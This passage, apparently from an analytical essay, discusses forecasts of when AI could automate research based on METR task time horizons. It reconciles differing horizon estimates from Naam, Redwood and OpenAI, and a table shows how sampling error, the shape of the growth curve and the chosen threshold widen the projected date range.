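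Much of the disagreement between Naam and Redwood may come from using different success rates and from whose working time defines a task's length. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes on its own tasks. Faisal reports a horizon of about 40 hours for OpenAI's strongest public model, which is 18 times longer, but this gap is smaller than the one Naam finds at 80%. METR also measures tasks by how long they take a newcomer, and newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI measured its tasks by how long its own staff would take, that difference alone could shrink the 18-fold gap to a factor between one and four, which is consistent with Redwood's estimate.

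Naam knew about the newcomer problem but thought it too small to explain his figures. At 80% success he is probably right, because a fivefold correction leaves OpenAI's gap at a factor of about seven, and even an 18-fold correction leaves it at nearly two. The 80% gap matters more for automation. An agent that fails one task in five needs someone to find the failures, and in research that can take as long as doing the work.

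Longer horizons don't translate directly into less human work either. Kwa points out that when an agent needs half as many interventions, each one will probably take more labour, because the agent fails in more complicated ways. To convert a horizon into a research speed-up, someone would have to record how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them, checking their output and writing code themselves. Measures of coding uplift are meant to capture this directly, but the larger estimates so far rely on staff judging their own speed.

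Research taste is even harder to test. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. AI models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks in November.

### How wide an honest interval is

The table shows how much three sources of error shift the projected date of an automated researcher. The projection starts from Opus 4.6 and a threshold of one working year, and each row varies one source of error while holding the others fixed.

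| Source of error | Range | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 95% intervals for Opus 4.6's horizon and for the 131-day doubling time | November 2027 to August 2029 |
| Growth curve | Each doubling 10% shorter to 10% longer | January 2028 to October 2029 |
| Threshold | One working month to three working years | June 2027 to April 2029 |

The range in each row spans 21 or 22 months. If the errors are independent and each range covers 95% of the possibilities, the combined interval is about three years wide, and sampling error accounts for about a third of the variance. Even if METR eliminated the sampling error with unlimited tasks and runs, the interval would still be two and a half years wide.

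Only the range in the sampling row comes from data. The other two are guesses, and the growth-curve range is cautious, since Kwa's example moved the date by 22 years. The gap between METR's tasks and real research could add from four months, for a twofold gap, to 22 months, for Naam's 33-fold gap, unless the threshold already accounts for it. Kokotajlo's one-year threshold may do so, since few individual research tasks take a person a year.

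A reasonable horizon-based forecast for automated research ranges from 2027 to the mid-2030s, with a real chance of a later date. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the growth curve, because almost all the late dates come from trends that slow down. Uncertainty about the threshold adds a year or two, and sampling error adds about as much. The November forecasts of 2027 are much narrower because they rely on METR's very uncertain estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.
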